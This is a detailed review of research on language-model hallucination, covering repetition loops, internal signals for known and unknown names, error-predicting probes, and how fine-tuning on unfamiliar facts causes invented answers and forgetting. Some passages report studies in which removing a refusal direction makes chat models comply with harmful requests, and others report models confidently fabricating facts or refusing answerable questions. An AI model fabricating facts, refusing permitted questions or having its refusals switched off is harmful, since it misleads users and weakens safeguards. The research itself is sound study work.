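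A detector that looks for low token probabilities can wrongly rate a repetitive loop as confident text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and found that greedy decoding led to repetition in 82% of cases. In these loops, the probabilities were high from the start and rose with each cycle. Loops are also weak evidence of a missing fact, since they were common here even though the prompts did not ask for one.

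Loops can still help a reader judge what came before them. In Pythia-12B's lists, correct facts almost always came first, then inventions, then repetitions. To measure this order, the team scored a correct fact as 3, a hallucination as 2 and a repetition as 1, and compared each item's score with the next. A list whose scores never rise, like the list of planets, fits the order perfectly. (The published formula reverses the inequality, presumably by mistake.) For every pair of model and dataset tested, the order differed significantly from random (p < 10⁻⁸).

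Part of that result follows from how the items are labeled, because an item cannot be a repetition until it has appeared once. But the labels don't explain why correct facts come before invented ones. When a list starts to loop, the lines just before the loop are the most suspect. If a tuned model stops before it loops, this warning is missing, and the invented items may remain.

When the output doesn't loop, a user can ask again and see whether the answer changes. How well this works depends on the model. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compares LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens, on 347 prompts where both hallucinated. Over three runs, LLaDA mainly repeated one wrong answer on 69.8% of the prompts, while Dream did so on 19.1%. Neither model mainly abstained on more than 2.2% of the prompts.

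### Whether base models ever decline

No Pythia model declined to list works for the invented subjects in FakeQAMPARI. The prompt made declining unlikely because it ended with "1.", which is most naturally followed by a title.

To make ending a list more natural, Ivgi and colleagues put three short, complete lists before each TriviaFacts and QAMPARI question, and a new topic followed each list when its answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo base models still produced more than seven made-up items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 changed topic much more often, in some cases leaving an average of as many as 20 of the 25 lines unfilled.

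The Llama models may have stopped because they ran out of facts, or because they were copying the length of the examples, which had two, six and five items. An early stop can be misleading. Pythia-410M also changed topic often, but mostly by writing a list of about five items and then repeating the whole list indefinitely.

The team added an instruction for the tuned models to give only facts they were sure of and then stop, but nearly all of these models invented more than before.

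Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 such requests to three base models and counted replies that opened with phrases like "I cannot". The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both types of model refused 3% of harmless requests.

Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included its refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened refusal by adding a vector to its activations, it often produced claims that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. These replies are closer to "I don't know" than a moral objection is, but they were responses to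 harmful requests, not to gaps in knowledge.

How often a base model refuses depends heavily on how the prompt is framed. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. These tests didn't measure whether a base model refuses more often when it lacks the answer.

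### Loops and inventions in newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated the list experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but some newer studies test parts of the order. Loops have reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave such models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

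Larger models still loop less within a family, as in the 2024 study, but training a model to reason can bring back looping that earlier progress had mostly removed. Difficulty also matters, as OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) similarly reports repeated flawed reasoning in the wrong answers of reasoning models, but none in two Qwen2.5 models not trained to reason. Neither result shows what these models do when they lack a fact about a person or a place.

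*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the closest recent test of invention, evaluates 17 models on requests for code that cannot work, because the task either is impossible in theory or relies on something plausible that doesn't exist. Confident fabrication was the most common form of hallucination in every model. Two MiniMax reasoning models also sometimes used up their output budget on reasoning and never answered.

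Some models warned the user that something was wrong, then wrote the code anyway. These warnings accompanied 4% of hallucinations in the two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and 29% in the three models that hallucinated least. The trend across all 17 models could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

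## Internal signals that separate known from unknown names

When asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B appropriately replies that it has no access to such information. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, it replies "Berlin, Germany" without any warning, although it gets every fact about him wrong. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a warning sign inside the network at the point where it has processed the name but not yet written anything.

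### Finding the directions in a base model

A single concept usually involves many of a token's activations at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed vector (also called a direction), each a is the strength of that dictionary entry, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of active entries, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what an entry represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

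Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma autoencoders learned their dictionaries from the base models and pretraining text, so post-training did not affect them.

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a public database. The model completed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The team dropped the names in between.

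They scored each dictionary entry by the difference between how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. For example, an entry active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 (invented figures). To find an entry that works for any kind of name, they took each entry's lowest score across the four categories and chose the entry with the highest minimum. They did this once for known names and once for unknown ones, leaving out entries active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

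The entry for known names responds to "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the entry for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown entry was active more often and the known entry less often, as expected.

The labels are rough because a model can guess a fact about a name it has never seen, or fail to recall facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues found many such recall failures in strong models, and Ferrando's test would label those names unknown. The directions therefore separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't, whatever the reason.

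### Steering the chat model

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the team used steering, which means adding a multiple of one vector to the chat model's activations. They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and counted standard refusal phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

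Without steering, the model refused some questions in each category. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for players, films, cities and songs. Editing the weights so that no layer could write along this direction cut refusals sharply, while adding the known direction reduced them only slightly. Ten randomly chosen dictionary entries served as a control. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

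All of these counts come from unknown names. The paper also states that steering makes the model refuse to answer questions about names it knows. In its example, the model gives LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio before steering, but afterwards responds that it cannot provide personal details. In the opposite example, adding the known direction leads Gemma to describe Wilson Brown, an unknown name, as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

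The steering was also strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activations it changed. As the strength increases, the paper's listed replies about Leo Barnhorst go from Berlin to Germany, then to two refusals and a statement that no information about him is available. At a strength of 500, within the range used in the main experiment, the model calls him a professional soccer player. Beyond 700, it produces fragments and a different surname. So adding more of the unknown direction doesn't reliably make the model more cautious about a particular name.

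The effect depends partly on attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Certain heads in the later layers copy a fact from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction reduced their attention even to known names, which would leave the model with less information for its answer.

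Gemma makes poor use of this signal when asked about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted the answer only a little. Reading the activations may therefore reveal more about whether a name is known than asking the model does.

### Familiar names with missing facts

Anthropic's circuit study of its Claude model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes a related mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses that default. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that directions for familiar names help determine whether a model answers or abstains.

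Such a mechanism can fail on a half-familiar name, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Suppose a model has often seen Ilse Varnholt's name in lists of botanists but has never read where she was born. If the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, the model will guess her birthplace. It would have refused if the name had been completely unfamiliar.

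Ferrando's experiment can't test this case directly, because the team dropped names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. Even for names in the known group, the model may lack many facts. A film counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, although the questions covered its director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast.

Gemma may also work differently from Claude. Strengthening the known direction had little effect on Gemma's refusals, though it should have switched them off if refusal were the default. Removing the unknown direction had a large effect, which suggests that Gemma 2 2B needs a positive signal of unfamiliarity before it refuses.

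A further search by Ferrando and colleagues addresses missing facts more directly. They looked for dictionary entries whose activity, before the answer began, differed between questions that chat models answered correctly and questions they answered incorrectly. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, the best entry separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this entry responds to phrases about undisclosed matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The test excludes players because the model refused almost every question about them.

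### Directions that survive post-training

The directions in Ferrando's study came from a base model and still worked in its chat version. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two other directions in the same way, one for truth and one for refusal. Their main models were the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and Meta's chat version. The last two were each trained directly from the base model, so they aren't successive stages of one recipe.

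To find a truthfulness direction, the researchers gave each model two true and two false statements with labels, followed by a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A classifier built on the base model's direction worked about as well on the post-trained models as one built on their own activations. On statements about cities, for example, it classified 95.9% correctly in Meta's chat model, against 94.7% for the chat model's own classifier. Across six sets of statements, the two classifiers' accuracies differed by at most four percentage points.

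Adding or subtracting the direction also changed a model's verdict on a statement. The effects of the base model's direction and the post-trained model's own direction differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

For refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the resulting direction should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the share of the 100 requests in each test that the model refused.

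| Model and test | No change | Model's own direction | SFT model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, harmful requests, direction removed | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| SFT, harmless requests, direction added | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
| Meta's chat model, harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Meta's chat model, harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

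The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on Meta's chat model, although the chat model's own direction controls its refusals almost completely. Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers poorly. The 85% in the second row is a clear exception, because the base direction could make the SFT model refuse most harmless requests, even though removing it did not change how the model responded to harmful ones.

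These refusals concern harmful requests, so they don't show whether a direction for "I don't know" would transfer. They also don't contradict Ferrando's result, because a direction that marks a name as unfamiliar can remain while post-training changes how the model responds to that name. Google included training data that encourages Gemma 2 to refuse in order to reduce hallucinations, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training used a signal the base model already had.

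The truthfulness result is also limited because the test statements are simple and the model reads them instead of producing them. A model that wrongly associates a person with a city would presumably represent the false statement linking them as true, so the direction is better described as tracking what the model represents as true.

### Uncertainty after pretraining alone

Base models also carry information about whether their next answer will be right. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict this for 16 datasets covering facts, science, mathematics, common sense and programming. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the best layer for each dataset, the classifier was right 76% of the time on the factual questions in PopQA and TriviaQA, and 58% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics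 problems.

The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is appropriate only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If a model gets 70% of its answers wrong, a classifier that always predicts an error is right 70% of the time. AUROC doesn't have this problem, but the paper reports accuracy.

More surprisingly, the classifiers had little in common. The directions for different datasets were often almost perpendicular, and a classifier trained on one dataset typically performed close to chance on another. Classifiers transferred better within a subject, such as between three sets of mathematics problems. Cohen and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces several kinds of uncertainty. They also report that instruction tuning improved the classifiers, though in their best-layer results only Llama 3.1 8B gained on average and Qwen3-14B did not.

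Alternatively, each classifier may pick up features of the questions that happen to correlate with errors in one dataset, such as an obscure topic or a long list of answers. Accuracy on the same dataset can't distinguish between these explanations, so the most informative tests train a classifier on one kind of question and apply it to another.

### Predicting an error before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran such a test on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Subtracting the average activation before wrong answers from the average before right ones gave a direction, and they used a new question's position along it to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They computed the direction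 on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to other questions.

They compared it with two alternatives. One asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. The other trained a classifier on the question's wording, using a text representation from a separate OpenAI model, so it had no access to the activations of the model being judged. If those activations only reflected how hard a question looks, this classifier should do about as well as a method that uses them.

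On TriviaQA itself, it did slightly better. On other subjects, the direction from the activations was ahead of the best alternative, by these margins in AUROC:

- 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people
- 0.05 to 0.18 on the countries of cities
- 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic gold medals
- 0.28 to 0.39 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2

No method predicted success well on the word problems in GSM8K, and the direction's predictions were close to chance however much training data it had. This is probably because the activations are read before the model starts on a multi-step problem, when they may not yet contain information about the step that will go wrong.

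Finding the direction took little data. Just 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Some models replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, mainly on questions with low scores. This links the signal to abstention, but the models also gave wrong answers, so they evidently didn't use it consistently.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the clearest signal in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Cohen found almost no benefit from size, but compared only Llama base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

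### Catching invented names in long answers

A long answer can mix dozens of true and false details, and a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which are false. Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes. They prompted models for detailed answers on medicine, law, history and other topics, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from activations near the end of the network.

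They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. Unlike the linear probe, LoRA changes the model slightly and can affect its answers. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.3 70B are below. Perplexity measures how unlikely the generated token was under the model's predictions, and entropy measures how widely the probability was spread over possible tokens.

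| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had the advantage of labelled training data, including short answers to trivia questions. They were not trained on HealthBench or MATH, so those rows are better evidence. The probes' lead was less consistent with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, plain entropy reached 0.94 and the linear probe reached 0.92.

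An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the unsupported details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in an answer with 40 true details and 10 invented ones, the probe would catch about seven of the invented details, miss three and wrongly flag four true ones.

Errors in the labels limit what these scores can show. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 details. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 81% of these errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe trained to find suspicious names can also miss false claims that connect two real things, such as a real person and a real university she never attended.

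A probe attached to one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when that model read another model's answers. So the signal can't depend entirely on the model's state while it is guessing. Some of it must arise when the model reads a name that doesn't fit what it has learned, which is close to what Ferrando's directions detect.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop answers in progress. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system abstained as soon as a token's probe score was too high, accuracy on the remaining answers rose. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical for real use.

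### Detectors that fail on new data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that detectors often learn features of a dataset instead of signs of hallucination. They examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write from supplied documents or data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

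A rule that flags every text written from structured data, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole set. ReDeEP, a leading activation-based detector, scored 0.73 to 0.75. The version that scored 0.73 overall scored only 0.64 within questions, 0.58 within summaries and 0.40 within structured data, which is worse than guessing. So most of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart.

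The team then took five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another dataset of questions about supplied texts. All five, including a simple linear probe, scored between 0.48 and 0.55. This objection also applies to the trained classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison, because it was trained on examples from every dataset in the test.

The successful transfers by Moreno Cencerrado's and Obeso's teams are only a partial answer, because both concern facts that a model must recall from training, whereas an error in RAGTruth may be a misreading of a document. A signal that the model doesn't recognise a name has little bearing on whether it copied a figure correctly. Transfer also weakened between short and long factual answers in Obeso's results, where probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

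Dubanowska and colleagues recommend detecting something narrower than hallucination in general, and their first suggestion is to check whether a model knows a given name. They also recommend testing every detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on and comparing it with simple rules like theirs.

### Whether the signal tracks recall or truth

A detector that transfers well between factual datasets could still miss false answers that draw on real associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the name, which can happen even when the answer is false. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is also wrong, but it is recalling a real association, because he lived and worked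 there.

To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of attention from the name. They called an error associated if the block changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

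Detectors were much worse at catching associated errors than unassociated ones. For Llama, a probe on the last token's activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors. When the detector used the answer's probability instead, the AUROC fell from 0.86 for unassociated errors to 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than guessing.

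The method makes some of this gap likely because it labels errors as associated when they resemble correct answers in one internal respect. Such errors should be harder to detect from activations. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity for attention. They add that disrupting the activations at the name or the last token, which played no part in the labeling, also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. Still, 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations do contain some information about these errors that the answer's probability lacks.

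Associated errors, which are harder to detect, made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but a larger share for well-known subjects. Among the most popular names, measured by Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. The share might be even higher in a chat model that already declines to answer about unfamiliar names.

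The same division limits what refusal training can do. After the team fine-tuned Llama to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged, the model refused on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on new associated errors to only 33%. A model taught to decline when a name is unfamiliar would therefore still make most mistakes like the one about Obama, and it would refuse some questions it could have answered correctly.

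## Supervised fine-tuning on facts the base model lacks

Some answers a model imitates in SFT contain facts it never learned in pretraining. Suppose one answer gives the birthplace of Ilse Varnholt, a botanist the model has never read about. The model can lower its training loss by memorising the town, or by learning to name a likely town whenever it doesn't recognise a botanist. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others had suggested that such examples teach a model to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by varying how many of the training facts were new to the model.

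### Varying the share of unknown facts

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from Wikidata. To grade each fact, they put the question to the base model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. For each set they recorded one answer from greedy decoding and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question.

| Grade | Base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
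|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer right with all ten sets | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer right with some sets | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, but a random sample sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

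The team then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They either stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered facts that were not in the fine-tuning sets, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

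The model's test accuracy was lower when it trained on more unknown facts, however long the training lasted. This could have been because it had fewer useful examples to learn from, so the team deleted the unknown facts and trained on what remained. The deletion made almost no difference to accuracy with early stopping, but raised it a great deal after 50 passes. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so early stopping ended the run before it had learned most of them.

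A simple regression describes the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

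Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy even on the facts the model knew best. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 98.4% after 50 passes. These figures are close to a worst case, because a normal SFT run uses far fewer passes, and they come from one model answering short questions.

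Gekhman and colleagues also changed the training answers to the unknown questions to "I don't know". They used a training set that was half known and half unknown. After 50 passes, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 38.8% right. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it was right on 34% of all questions, wrong on 21% and declined 44%. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as the first model, and its share of correct answers was about four percentage points lower.

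### Why unfamiliar examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for the change. When a model has nothing in its pretraining that links a question to its answer, it can still reduce its average loss by making the same blind guess for all such questions. The best blind guess is the distribution P that minimises

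Σ −log P(answer)

summed over the unfamiliar training examples. The minimum gives each answer a probability equal to its share among those examples.

An invented dataset has questions about 40 botanists the base model doesn't recognise. The answer is Berlin for 20 of them, Hamburg for ten and Vienna for ten. Without knowing which answer belongs to which botanist, the model can do no better than assign 50% to Berlin and 25% to each of the other cities, for an average loss of 1.04. When someone later asks about Varnholt, another unfamiliar botanist, the model names one of these cities. If the developer instead labels all 40 examples "I don't know", the model can reach zero loss by giving that reply a probability of 1, and "I don't know" becomes its default answer about Varnholt. To learn this, the model only has to detect that a name is unfamiliar, not memorise any of the 40 names, and the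 directions that Ferrando and colleagues found suggest that base models can already do so.

The "I don't know" labels have to go on examples that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, each with different labels. The first was trained on the correct answer to every example, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples, and it increasingly declined instead. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

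A multiple-choice test shows the copying more plainly. The training answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. Nothing about the subject matter favours those letters, so the model must have learned this preference from the unfamiliar training examples.

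A model can also copy a default level of detail from its fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on full biographies, a model wrote that Edith Wilson was first lady from 1958 to 1962 and the wife of Lyndon Johnson. (Her husband was Woodrow Wilson.) After fine-tuning on answers that left out unfamiliar details, it wrote only that she was a former first lady. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of default in models trained by reinforcement learning, where it depends on the reward.

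They point out that their explanation covers completely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar. Cheang and colleagues likewise found that refusal training prevented few of the errors based on real associations.

### More accurate answers, less accurate model

Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* (2024) that better training answers can make a model worse if it copies their level of detail. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies from memory and with retrieved documents. In an automated check of each statement, 39.1% of those written from memory were correct, compared with 55.4% of those written with documents.

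The team then fine-tuned the same base model on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others without giving it documents. The model scored 37.9% after training on the biographies written from memory and 35.7% after training on the more accurate ones. It made about the same number of correct statements per biography in both cases, but training on the more accurate biographies raised the number of false statements from 21.8 to 23.7.

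That difference is small and comes from one model, but preference tuning made it much larger. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO with the document-supported biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, the score fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false statements per biography. When both answers came from the model and were ranked by accuracy, the score rose to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to facts that the model didn't know. Rejecting everything the model wrote from memory probably also contributed to the decline under DPO, because it penalises the true statements along with the false ones.

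### New names that displace old facts

Copying a default answer explains guesses about unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't readily explain why PaLM 2-S lost about two fifths of its correct answers to highly known questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat this loss as forgetting. They define "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their results don't directly concern unknown questions.

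When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The unknown facts reduced accuracy less in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which ended at 85–86% with them and 95–97% without them.

To find out what causes the forgetting, the team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. After a million facts, accuracy on real places was 39 percentage points below its peak with realistic names, but at most 4 points below with identifiers. This suggests that a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain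 the forgetting, because its effect shouldn't depend on the form of the new names.

The researchers made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Training on 10,000 facts of each kind gave intermediate results. They measured the names' similarity to real cities in the base model's activations, before fine-tuning.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
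|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which the network links a vector for each name to a vector for its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old name by

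η · c(y) · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, c(y) depends on how closely y matches the new answer, and the last factor measures the overlap between the vectors of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough steps of this kind, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The calculation predicts which names cause more forgetting, but not how much.

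The team also tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they first trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy, and then continued on the full set with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

The KL term penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the copy. With this penalty, the model still learned 93% of the new facts, against 95% in ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the old facts ended at 91% instead of 78%. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the old facts at 81–83%.

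The other remedy was to freeze part of the network. When only the attention weights could change, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering without teaching new facts. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training only the attention weights was not enough, and the team had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

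Both remedies also helped on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, though the problem was smaller there. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the base model had known well from 82.1% to 79.5%, a difference of about six answers out of 229. Accuracy rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

### Where imitation and forgetting predict different results

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the results with identifiers are evidence against imitation. The model saw equally many unknown facts in both conditions, so if it was learning a general habit of guessing, both should have done similar damage. This is a good argument against a habit of guessing on every question, but a weaker one against Kang's version, in which the model guesses only about unfamiliar subjects. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city, and Milan was already familiar, so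 Kang's explanation doesn't predict much damage to answers about Milan in either condition.

The two explanations differ more clearly on other tests:

- **Well-known facts.** Forgetting predicts new errors on familiar subjects whose names resemble the new ones, while imitation predicts little change. The results from PaLM 2-S and Qwen favour forgetting.
- **Invented places after self-distillation.** Preserving old facts should cure forgetting. But the model has still learned to name a country for thousands of unfamiliar places and has never learned to decline, so imitation predicts that it would go on guessing about a new one. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this.
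- **"I don't know" labels.** Imitation predicts that these labels make a model decline unfamiliar questions, as they did for both Gekhman and Kang. If forgetting works through overlap, the labels should also push "I don't know" onto known names that resemble the relabelled ones. The correct answers that Gekhman's relabelled model lost are consistent with this, but it may also have declined questions it knew only weakly.

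Both processes can operate in the same model, and Kaplan and colleagues make the same point about the explanations they compare. A remedy for one process may not affect the other. Self-distillation protects knowledge the model already had, while relabelling changes how it responds when it lacks the answer.

### Limiting the training answers to what the base model knows

A developer can avoid both problems by removing facts the base model lacks from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* compares several ways of doing this on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a dataset of answers written by volunteers. The base model was Qwen 3 4B.

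The simplest method, from *FLAME*, replaces the written answer to a factual question with one from the base model. Evidence Rewrite does the same but checks the base model's claims against Wikipedia and keeps only those with support. UNIT, an earlier method, starts from the written answer and removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability.

Recall Rewrite also starts from the written answer, but tests the base model's recall. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the original answer without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. This removed 21% of the factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

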